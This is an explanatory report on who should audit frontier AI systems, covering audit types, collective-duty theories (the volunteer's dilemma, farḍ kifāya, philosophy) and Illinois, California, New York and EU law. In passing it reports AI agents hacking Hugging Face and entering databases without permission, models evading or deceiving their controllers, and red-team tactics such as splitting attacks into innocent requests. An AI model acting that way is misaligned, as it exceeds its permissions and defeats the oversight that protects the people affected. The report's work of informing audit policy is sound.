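# Collective responsibility for auditing frontier AI: who must verify systems and how audits may be delegated

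## What is an audit of a frontier AI system, and who takes part in it?

In an audit of a frontier AI system, auditors examine a developer's systems or practices against stated claims or standards and report a conclusion. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that run on them, such as chatbots and coding agents. The developer is the company that trains a frontier model and decides when to release it and how people may use it. Nearly everyone bears some of the risk from these systems, but the facts needed to judge them (how the developer trained a model, what its own tests found, which safeguards it runs) mostly stay inside a handful of companies.

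*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, defines a model as frontier while its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore leave the class without changing. The proposal uses capability rather than computing power or research spending on the grounds that capability bears more directly on risk. It also treats any company that substantially extends an existing model, by further training or by giving it new tools, as a developer, while an insurer that only uses a bought-in model for its help desk is a customer.

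The question became pressing in 2026 because risks that had been hypothetical turned into recorded events. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) recounts how models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of September, the leading American developers had promised to work with outside auditors under a voluntary White House accord. But Krywko pointed out that month, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

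### Tests and verdicts

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. For example, if a developer announces that its new model will not help an attacker break into a computer network, researchers might test this claim by giving the model a batch of break-in tasks on a practice network and counting how many it completes.

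That count is evidence but not yet an audit. ISO, the international standards organization, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging how far it meets the audit's criteria, as reproduced by ANSI, the American standards institute. So an auditor must have a criterion and judge the result against it. The evidence may include evaluations, documents, system logs and interviews with staff.

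In an adversarial test, the examiner tries to make the system or its safeguards fail. The practice is modeled on penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its own computers. Brundage and colleagues describe testers looking for failures that no checklist covers and chaining small weaknesses together. Someone testing the network claim this way might pose as a system administrator, or split the attack into a dozen requests that each look innocent, rather than simply ask for an attack and record the refusal.

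The claim also has to be more exact before anyone can audit it. It could mean that the model lacks the skill to break into networks, that it has the skill but declines to use it for strangers, or that a separate filter catches its dangerous answers. An auditor who can switch the filter off can tell a weak model from a well-guarded one. Without that access, the auditor learns only that the system produced no usable attack. Brundage and colleagues include this access in even the lowest of their four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's access and methods justify. Someone must also decide what counts as help, since a clear explanation of how firewalls work is useful to both attackers and defenders.

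An audit depends partly on the developer having kept decent records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines "auditability" as a system's capacity to undergo independent assessment, which depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs. If a developer never recorded which version of its filter was running in March, auditors cannot check its claim about the filter for that month, even if the developer is willing to be audited.

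### Developer, customer and third party

Quality specialists classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the organization being audited. In a first-party audit, an organization examines itself. In a second-party audit, the auditor is a customer or someone the customer has hired. ASQ, the American Society for Quality, notes that a contract is in place and that the findings may affect what the customer buys. A third-party auditor is independent of both the organization and its customer. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of a laboratory, owned by neither the toy maker nor the buyer, that tests a sample toy for heavy metals. ISO's notes, as reproduced by ERA, the European Union's railway agency, include government agencies among the bodies that carry out third-party audits.

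All three kinds of examiner could test the network claim. The developer's security staff would attack the model before release. A bank thinking of buying it might hire testers to try it against a copy of the bank's own network, but they would be checking only whether the bank is safe. An attacker might use the same model against a hospital that has no contract with the developer and no say in what the bank's testers look for. A third-party auditor is supposed to cover the hospital's interest.

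Outsiders trust a developer's own examiners the least, even though those examiners know the most. Verma and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in how organizations run internal audits and partly to the results rarely being shared outside the company. Brundage and colleagues add that a company racing to release a model has a conflict of interest in judging whether the model is too risky to release, and that its safety staff may come under pressure to sign off early. Outside examiners avoid that conflict, but they often lack the access to see what matters. Still, government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is decent evidence that outside examination adds something, though it doesn't show how much the institutes missed.

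### The chain of roles

In a third-party audit, the developer makes a claim and the auditor examines it. An accrediting body formally recognizes the auditor as competent and independent. A state may require the audit, and the public relies on the result. The table traces the network claim through these participants.

| Party | What it does about the claim | What it knows | What it must take on trust |
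|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | States the claim, tests the model, runs the safeguards | How it trained the model, what its tests found, past incidents | That its staff looked hard enough and reported what they found |
| Auditor | Tests the model and safeguards, reads records, reports a conclusion | Whatever it tested, read or heard in interviews | That the developer withheld nothing important and that customers get the version it tested |
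| Accrediting body | Checks the auditor's skills, methods and financial ties | How the auditor works in general | That the auditor did careful work on this model |
| State | May require the audit and act on the report | The report, and any incidents the developer discloses | The auditor's findings and the accrediting body's judgement |
| Public | Uses the model, or lives with others using it | The published part of the report | Nearly all of the above |

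An audit reduces how much people have to trust the developer, but it still depends on trust. Kahn (2026) observed in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that without audits, consumers, businesses and governments have to believe what developers say about their own tests. With an audit, they can believe an auditor who should have less to gain from a favourable answer, backed by an accrediting body that checks whether the auditor is competent and independent of the company. That is a real improvement if each party does its part. The weakest point is probably that the auditor relies on the developer to reveal everything relevant. An auditor cannot test a version of the model that nobody has mentioned, and Brundage and colleagues treat proving that nothing material is missing as a central difficulty of the most demanding audits.

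Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the chain to accountancy, where private firms examine a company's books under rules that public authorities set. In AI, only parts of the chain exist. According to Singer and colleagues, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The state can thus act as verifier without a private auditor. The outside evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to bring into their companies are closer to the auditor in the table, but the arrangement has no legal backing, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the companies keep considerable control over what the evaluators see and investigate. The strongest proposals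 would change that. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, cites one in Massachusetts that would give independent auditors advance access to models and the power to question the firms.

### Duty, work and liability

Being "responsible" for auditing can mean having the duty to see that someone verifies a system, doing the verification, or being liable if the system causes harm. Discussions tend to conflate these, though they can fall on different parties. A legislature might order the developer to have its network claim checked, and the developer could meet that duty by hiring a specialist firm to do the work. If an attacker later uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, a court must still decide who pays. The developer may be liable even though it commissioned the audit in good faith. Whether the auditor is also liable is a separate question, and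 the answer presumably depends in part on the quality of its work. The duty could also rest with the state, which might do the work in its own laboratory or contract it out. Much verification is also done without any duty, as when a university group tests a new model because the problem is interesting.

OpenAI's position in November 2026 had all of these elements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company had signed up four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to do the work. Any obligation OpenAI had to arrange that work came from its own signature on the White House accord. Liability was for the courts to decide. California had just sued the company, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. Hiring evaluators does not resolve that lawsuit, and a judgment in it would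 not establish whether OpenAI's next model is safe.

Brundage and colleagues expect a credible audit to help a company show that it took reasonable care, which matters in a negligence case. But an auditor can complete the job without removing the danger. If the auditor finds and reports that a model helps attackers, somebody else has to decide whether the model stays on sale. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington policy group, says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

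### What an audit can examine

The narrowest audit covers only the model, which the auditor judges by its answers. A wider audit covers the deployed product, which includes the filters around the model, its standing instructions, the tools it can operate and the monitoring of its users. An audit can also cover the company, including the models that only its staff use, the security of its files and computers, and how its managers decide what to release.

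Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should focus mainly on the company. They warn of what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor correctly assesses the thing examined but misjudges the risk. An audit of the public product could make this error about the network claim in several ways. The public model may refuse to help attackers while a preview version, built with looser safeguards for a business partner, does help them. The developer may relax a filter a week after the audit, or connect the model to a tool that scans networks, so that the report no longer describes the product in use. Outputs that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, since a model that rejects an open request for an attack may still write each component in a separate conversation. And someone who steals a copy of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produced, can run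 it without any filter.

The Hugging Face break-in points to a gap in the claim itself. The agents were OpenAI's own, working inside the company, and no outside attacker had asked for help. An auditor could have confirmed the network claim for every product on sale and still missed that danger. Auditors therefore have good reason to check for unintended behaviour as well as misuse, and to ask what a company does with models it has not released. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors examine governance, meaning who makes the safety decisions and under what pressure, and computing hardware, because computing time that a company cannot account for may point to an undeclared training run.

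The case for the wider audit comes partly from people with a stake in it. Brundage founded an institute that campaigns for independent audits, and several of his co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments. The wider audit also faces a serious objection on the merits. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and co-author, told NPR that each step from model to system to several interacting systems adds new sources of variation to the result. "It's a mess," she said. A team can repeat a test of one model under fixed conditions, but it can't hold a whole company fixed in the same way. Still, defenders of narrow audits will find the abstraction errors hard to answer, because precision doesn't make a result about the wrong object more relevant. It seems sensible to keep the narrow tests and have the auditor state what must be true of the rest of the company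 for each result to hold, which is close to what Brundage and colleagues recommend.

The scope of outside audits has begun to widen. At the end of 2025, by their account, outside assessments still dealt mostly with models and seldom with the organizations behind them. By October 2026, Anthropic had authorized a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its security practices as well as its models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The four engagements at OpenAI cover different subjects. Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Transluce is looking for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, which are meant to show that a model does as its developer intends. METR is examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest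 run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and Goodfire is analysing models while they train. As ITPro describes them, none of these tasks tests whether a stranger could use the model to break into a network.

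## Who owes the duty to verify when everyone is affected and few can do it?

Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire were not negligent in leaving that question out of their work at OpenAI, because they had not agreed to answer it. The hospital in the earlier example cannot answer it. Its insurer could perhaps hire someone to do so, but may assume that a regulator is checking, and the regulator may assume that the developer is. Everyone here wants the network claim checked and has a plausible reason to leave that to someone else, so a duty they all share could easily go unmet.

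### Waiting for a volunteer

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled this kind of standoff as a game. Each of N people gains b if at least one of them does a job, and anyone who does it loses a smaller amount, c. They all choose at the same time. Each person does better by holding back if someone else will do the job and by doing it if no one else will, so no choice is best in every case.

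Ideally, one person volunteers and the others hold back. There are N such outcomes, one for each possible volunteer, and Diekmann (1993) later observed that people usually can't reach any of them without coordination. Game theorists instead model strangers who cannot talk using the equilibrium in which everyone holds back with the same probability, q. (In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.) A volunteer gets b − c for certain. Someone who holds back gets b unless everyone else also holds back, for an average of b(1 − q^(N−1)). People will choose at random only if the two options are worth the same on average, so q^(N−1) = c/b. Each person therefore holds back with probability (c/b)^(1/(N−1)), and the probability that nobody volunteers is (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

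If the cost is a tenth of the benefit, the results are as follows.

| People in the group | Chance that each holds back | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 77.4% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 9.8% |
| No limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 10% |

A crowd is thus less reliable than a pair, though the chance of total failure never exceeds c/b. Free-riding brings no advantage, since each person ends up with b − c on average, the same as from volunteering. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, found that failure still becomes more likely as the group grows, even if volunteers come forward anonymously and only one of them has to do the work, which is roughly how a public call for testers might run.

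Real groups may do better than theory predicts. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as expected, but that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer, contrary to the theory.

In the game, anyone in the group can do the job, but few people can audit a frontier model. A million hospital patients are not each deciding whether to audit one, because none of them could. The few teams with the skill can't just volunteer, since the developer controls access to the model without its filter and to the records behind the claim. In the game, the job is also done once one person has acted, whereas one team may test the network claim badly or only in part. So audits may be scarce because capable people are waiting for permission or money, rather than for each other to act.

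The standoff is more realistic among governments and large customers. Several governments could test the same model, and each would benefit if another did it first. These players differ in skill and in what testing would cost them. The equilibrium in which every player leaves the choice to chance seems a poor guide to what they would do. In it, the player with the lowest cost relative to its benefit tests least often, because its behaviour has to keep the more reluctant players undecided. People probably look instead to whoever is best placed to test. But the party best placed to examine a frontier model is its developer, whose verdict outsiders have the most reason to doubt.

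### Farḍ kifāya

Muslim jurists were writing about duties of this kind more than a thousand years before Diekmann. Islamic law has duties that every competent adult must perform in person, such as prayer and fasting. It also has *farḍ kifāya*, which Zulfiqar (2020), in *Collective Duties (farḍ kifāya) in Islamic Law*, translates literally as "sufficiency obligation". For example, the community must ensure that somebody washes and buries the dead, but not every member has to take part. Jurists hold that if some people perform the duty, it lapses for the rest, and if nobody performs it, everyone is at fault.

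The number of people needed depends on the task. Miqdadi (2026), in *The Communal Obligation (Al-Wajib 'ala al-Kifayah)*, gives the example that once someone has rescued a drowning person, nobody else can do so. Defending a town may need every available fighter. In scholarship, each additional scholar adds something, and a person who takes it up is still performing a duty even if others have already done so.

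According to Miqdadi, a mufti writing for Jordan's department of religious rulings, a person needs only a reasonable assumption that others have acted, not certainty, since demanding proof from everyone would cause great hardship. He accepts that if two groups each reasonably assume the other has buried a body, neither is at fault, even though nobody has buried it. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, except that people fail to act because of honest error rather than free-riding. Wahb (2021), in *Fard Kifayah*, reports a stricter view that when a community fails, responsibility spreads to anyone further away who knew of the need and could have met it, and even to people who did not know but could have asked.

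The duty can also fall on one person. If a remote village has only one doctor, treating the sick becomes that doctor's individual duty. The fourteenth-century Andalusian jurist al-Shāṭibī took a broader view. IslamOnline's *من هو المكلف بالفرض الكفائي* ("Who bears the communal duty?") explains his rule that a person with the necessary gifts and skills acquires an individual duty whenever the community's need remains unmet. Other people with the same skills may acquire it too.

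Jurists disagree about whom the duty addresses. Most hold that it addresses everyone capable of legal responsibility, arguing mainly that nobody can obey an order given to an unnamed "someone". Al-Qarāfī, a thirteenth-century jurist, added that an order to everyone gives each person a motive to act. A minority hold that the duty addresses only some people, because a duty on everyone would not lapse until everyone had performed it. The two views differ in practice when someone hears of a death and doubts whether anybody has washed the body. Ibn Qudāma, another jurist whom Miqdadi discusses, thought that the majority view requires this person to go and find out, while the minority view allows him to stay at home. Miqdadi sides with the majority, partly because anyone could otherwise excuse himself by saying that the order was meant for others.

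Al-Shāṭibī's position lies between these views. *Imam Al-Shatibi's Innovations in the Study of Sufficiency Seeking* (Djenane, 2024) describes him as agreeing that the demand is general when the duty is considered as a whole, but holding that only people fit to perform the act are required to do so. Part of his evidence is that the Prophet told his companion Abū Dharr, whom he judged too weak, not to hold command or manage an orphan's property. Both tasks are collective duties, and al-Shāṭibī reasoned that if the community neglected them, nobody could fairly blame Abū Dharr.

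People exempted as Abū Dharr was still have duties. Miqdadi reports from the majority's side that those who cannot perform the act must urge others to do it. According to the study *فرض الكفاية من منظور الإمام الشاطي* ("Collective obligation from the perspective of Imam al-Shāṭibī"), al-Shāṭibī held that they should enable the qualified and help them remove obstacles. He went further on public office, holding that those who can't govern must put a capable person in place and make him serve. This seems the most useful part of the doctrine for a task few people can do, because it makes those without the skills responsible for something specific.

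Muslim writers have begun to apply these ideas to new problems. *Islamic Law, Collective Obligations and Pursuing a Just Global Order* proposes collective obligations as a framework for addressing global inequality and poverty. AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, compare AI developers to physicians, whom the Islamic tradition held liable for foreseeable harm, and give communal obligations priority when people must choose between beneficial uses of AI. Applying the doctrine to audits is a further step, which this report offers as a comparison and not as a ruling.

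On that comparison, a sound audit of the network claim would relieve everyone else of the duty for the version tested, but the duty would return with a new model or a weaker filter. Auditing also resembles scholarship more than rescue, since a second team may find what the first one missed. An untrustworthy audit would relieve nobody. Wahb cites the eleventh-century jurist al-Māwardī, who held that impious scholars share the duty to seek knowledge but cannot discharge it for the community, because people must reject their rulings. Others can learn to test models, but only the developer can open its systems and records, so under al-Shāṭibī's rule opening them would be its individual duty from the start.

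The comparison is imperfect because a person who washes a body usually has nothing to gain from doing it badly, while a developer may gain a great deal from a lenient audit. It is also unclear who counts as the community. Zulfiqar notes that the jurists never defined the term and thinks they left it open on purpose, because they were working out who belonged to their moral community as they discussed these duties. When people in nearly every country use a model, any community smaller than all of humanity would leave out some of those at risk.

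### Can a crowd owe anything?

The jurists could place a duty on each believer because they recognized a lawgiver who addressed all of them. Secular philosophers have to explain how people who have never met and have no way to decide anything together could have a duty as a group.

Virginia Held argued in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) that strangers can be morally responsible for failing to act together. In one of her cases, passengers in a subway car watch one man attack another, and together they could easily stop him. Held thinks they can be responsible for not doing so because any reasonable person would see what they should do. In another case, bystanders want to free a man trapped in a collapsed building but disagree about how. She thinks they may be responsible for failing to organize themselves into a group that could have chosen a plan, though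 not for failing to carry out any particular one.

Auditing a frontier model is much more like the case of the collapsed building. The public may agree that someone should check the network claim, but reasonable people disagree about which tests would settle it and how much risk is acceptable. So on Held's account, the public's failure would be not creating a body that could decide.

The standard objection is that a duty requires an agent able to act on it, and a crowd can't deliberate and vote as a company or a state can. Stephanie Collins, in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013), accepts this and holds that a group needs a decision-making procedure to bear duties. The members of an unorganized group may still have individual duties to take steps towards forming a group that can act, while watching what the others do. Holly Lawford-Smith, in *What 'We'?* (2015), also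 thinks it is a mistake to attribute obligations to groups of uncoordinated people. She adds that telling people what "we" must do doesn't help any of them work out what to do alone.

Bill Wringe replies in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010) that an obligation can belong to one party and be addressed to another. Humanity as a whole could therefore bear a duty without being an agent, as long as the duty gives individuals something to do. The majority view of farḍ kifāya is similar, since it holds that God addresses individuals about a task for the community. Anne Schwenkenbecher takes a middle position in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (2013). She thinks that individuals in an unstructured group can hold a duty jointly if they can act together, but she rejects Wringe's conclusion that all human beings could jointly hold a duty to end poverty or limit climate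 change.

Verification would fail her test on the global scale for the same reason. A few evaluation groups or allied governments might pass it, since they can talk to each other and divide the work. Wringe's view captures something the narrower views leave out, that a world which leaves dangerous systems unchecked seems to have gone wrong as a whole, beyond the lapses of particular people. But it is hard to see what a hospital patient should do differently on learning that humanity, rather than each of its members, owes the duty. On either view, the patient owes some contribution towards a body that can act. Collins's version has the advantage of focusing on that contribution, so we can ask which available step a legislator or an insurer failed to take.

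### From a general duty to a particular one

In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), Robert Goodin argues that many special duties are ways of assigning general duties to particular people. Everyone on a beach has some duty to help a drowning swimmer, but if they all ran into the water they would get in each other's way. The swimmer does better if the beach has a lifeguard, who trains and keeps watch. The appointment makes the lifeguard's duty special, but the duty's purpose is still to save swimmers.

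Assigning a duty to one party therefore excuses the others only if that party carries it out. If the lifeguard is drunk, the other people on the beach can't ignore a drowning swimmer on the grounds that rescue is his job. Goodin draws a similar conclusion about refugees, who have no state to protect them and are therefore the residual responsibility of all states. A hospital in a country that cannot examine frontier models is in a somewhat similar position, because it depends on auditors and officials elsewhere whose instructions may not cover it.

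Assigning the duty to an organization can also fail because it is unclear who within it is responsible. Dennis Thompson wrote in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980) that when many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He criticizes the habit of blaming whoever sits at the top, who may have known little, or the whole organization, which lets each member off too lightly. He would rather judge what each person did by what that person knew and was free to do.

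One team trains a frontier model, another sets its filter, and a manager approves the release after reading a summary of an outsider's report. If the filter fails, each can truthfully say that someone else had information they lacked. An order that "the company" must verify its network claim may achieve little unless it names who must obtain the audit and who must act on a bad result. Otherwise the staff face the same volunteer's dilemma, in which each can leave the task to someone else.

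### Do developers owe it first?

The developer is the usual candidate for the duty to verify. That duty could be assigned based on who creates the risk, who profits, who is able to act or who has public authority, and these grounds don't all favor the same party.

Developers have the clearest duty to verify because they create the risk. The hospital faces a new danger because a company chose to train a capable model and release it. An attacker would share the blame, and probably bear most of it, but nobody can ask unknown attackers to arrange a safety check in advance. The developer can arrange one and delay the release until it is complete. The same duty applies to a company that retrains somebody else's model and removes its safeguards, since it has created a risk that the original developer may not have tested. A company that must have its model checked is not necessarily the right one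 to do the checking, just as a factory owner who must have a boiler inspected is not necessarily a suitable inspector.

Profit is a less reliable basis for the duty to verify. If the duty depended on profit, a charity that gave away a dangerous model would owe nothing, while a chip manufacturer that had never seen the model might owe a lot. Profit is a better reason for sharing the cost of verification, since investors and suppliers also gain from the developer's sales.

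Ability doesn't single out one party, since the developer has the knowledge and outside teams have the independence. It supports a duty on the developer to open its systems and a duty on competent outsiders to use that access well. But if ability were the only basis for the duty, it would be unfair to the outsiders. A small nonprofit that spent years learning to test models would owe audits without limit because everyone else had neglected to learn. Al-Shāṭibī's account reduces this unfairness by requiring everyone else to support those who are capable.

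The strongest objection to the claim that developers bear the duty first is that the state may be better placed to bear it. A developer that accepts a slow, thorough audit may lose ground to a rival that skips it, and no company can bind its competitors. A state can impose the same audit on all of them and compel any that refuse. It is also accountable to the people at risk, at least those within its borders. Zulfiqar notes that the jurists gave the ruler a similar role. They placed the duty to rescue an abandoned child on the community, but required the state to help pay for the child's needs, punish those who abandoned children, and take over guardianship where necessary.

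Yet if the state's duty came first, a developer could release a model unchecked wherever the legislature was slow, and say that nobody had asked for an audit. Governments may also want their own companies to win a technological race, and a state without skilled staff can demand an audit but not judge its quality. The more defensible view is that developers owe the duty first. They must obtain independent verification before exposing others to the risk, whether or not a law requires it. But they should not have the final say on whether they have met that duty, because they have too much at stake. A public authority, or a body that answers to one, should decide. A state that fails to set up such a body is itself at fault, but its failure doesn't cancel the developer's duty.

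Assigning the duty to verify to developers first risks making everyone else complacent, since a duty is assigned partly so that other people can attend to other things. Stating clearly what those people still owe would address this risk.

### What the rest still owe

Part of the duty is financial. Few people can test a model, but taxpayers and customers can help pay those who can. A test team that can't keep its staff will soon be unable to do the work that relieves everyone else of the duty. IslamOnline argues that when a collective duty exceeds what one person can do, the state and civil institutions must cooperate to perform it, and that the state should set up a body to organize and supervise the work. For auditing, this would mean paying for training and equipment before a crisis, when the need is easier to ignore.

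Money alone doesn't give verifiers access to a developer's records, so the public also owes them enough power to do the work. In a democracy, most people can help provide that power only through their representatives. Legislators have a more specific duty, because they can give an auditor the right to demand documents or a public body the right to stop a release. Where no suitable authority exists, people may have to begin without one. Wahb recounts that in the fifteenth century the jurist Ibn al-Humām told Muslim communities under non-Muslim rule, in Cordoba and Valencia among other places, to appoint a ruler and a judge as best they could. Similarly, professional societies and groups of customers could choose an evaluator together and refuse to buy from developers that deny it access. This would be weaker than a law and would do little about models that are never sold, but it is the kind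 of step Collins has in mind.

The remaining duty is to watch the auditors. Most people will never be able to repeat an audit, and Islamic law treats the question of when they may accept its result on trust separately, under *taqlīd*. But they can ask whether an audit took place, which version it covered and who paid for it. Journalists and lawmakers can ask on behalf of people who don't have the time. The jurists' allowance for reasonable assumptions spares the public from checking everything but leaves it some responsibility for what it assumes. A person who has read that a named, independent team tested the current model against network attacks may reasonably inquire no further. Somebody who knows only that the developer signed a voluntary accord has much less evidence and, like the neighbour who doubts whether anyone has washed the body, ought to find out.

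## Who is required to have frontier AI verified today?

In December 2026, no frontier AI law in force in the United States required developers to undergo an outside audit. Illinois had enacted such a requirement, but it would not take effect until 2028. California already required developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, and New York was about to do the same. The European Union had gained the power to examine models itself, but had so far only asked questions. Six companies had promised the White House that they would hire auditors by the end of the month.

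### Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its requirement for an annual independent audit begins a year later. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, traces much of the Act to the California and New York laws, which don't require such an audit.

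The duty applies to "large frontier developers". A frontier developer is anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It counts as large if it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. This test is easier to apply than the capability test that Brundage and colleagues prefer, but it may miss a company whose models match the best ones with less computing power. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after the start date has 90 days before the duty applies.

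From 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which the company treats a model as dangerous, its safeguards, the security of its model weights, and the models that only its staff use. The auditor checks whether the company has met these requirements and related rules on publishing risk assessments and making truthful statements. The Act itself does not limit how dangerous a model may be, so a company with lax thresholds could pass the audit. It would still have to publish those thresholds, and the auditor must also assess its internal controls in detail.

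The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the audit further. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network on its own fits this definition if it could do enough damage, but a stranger directing a model through the same break-in step by step doesn't clearly fit, because a human is overseeing the attack. An Illinois audit is therefore more likely to cover the kind of danger seen at Hugging Face than the network claim, unless the developer includes both in its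 framework.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accountancy firm that brings in specialists could apparently qualify. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which may not help much until there is an agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and Illinois has no counterpart to California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with accrediting AI auditors.

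The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The Act doesn't expressly mention access to the model, let alone to a version without its filter. An auditor who wanted to test the safeguards would have to argue that such access is reasonably necessary to judge compliance. This reading seems fair, but a developer could dispute it.

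The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied. It must also describe any material deviations, recommend improvements, explain the auditor's methods and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. But the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028.

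A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The same limits apply if it violates its own framework, so a critical audit could give the attorney general the basis for a case. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the Act gives no official the power to stop the release of a model that did badly in its audit. Even for the smallest company covered, the maximum first penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the prospect of a bad report becoming public may be a stronger incentive than the fine.

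### California and New York

California had considered going further than Illinois. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to assess risks and put safeguards in place before releasing a model, subject to third-party auditing and oversight by a new state board, according to the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

SB 53, which he signed in September 2025 and has been in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure instead. The legislature said it wanted more transparency and that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses the same definitions of a large frontier developer and of catastrophic risk as Illinois later adopted. It mentions third-party evaluators in two places. A large developer's framework must describe its approach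 to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. Before or when it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large developers must regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls counts if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in, in which no injuries were reported, might therefore count only if it met the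 conditions on deception. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, including any materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The state can therefore challenge a developer's claims, but SB 53 doesn't provide for officials to test models themselves.

New York's RAISE Act ended up close to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad obligations without being specific enough, so she signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to disclose the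 involvement of outside evaluators but does not require them to hire any.

New York is somewhat stricter in other respects. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk topic, and developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. A large developer must also file a statement identifying itself and its main owners before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer these rules at the developers' expense and may require further reporting or publication. The office could presumably demand more information about outside evaluations, but it probably could not order one, because the clause on additional requirements refers only to reporting and publication.

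### The European Union

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, to evaluate a model itself. The office may do this to check whether the model's provider (the company that supplies it) is complying with the Act, but only if the information already requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks that the most capable models could pose across the EU. In either case, it must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states.

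The European Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Some may come from its scientific panel, which can also trigger an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. Under the Commission's rules, panel members should be independent of every AI provider and be paid for tasks the AI Office gives them. In Illinois, by contrast, the company being audited hires the auditor.

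A general-purpose model provider that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. But the Commission decides whether to evaluate a model, and Article 92 does not require an audit of a provider that never receives a request.

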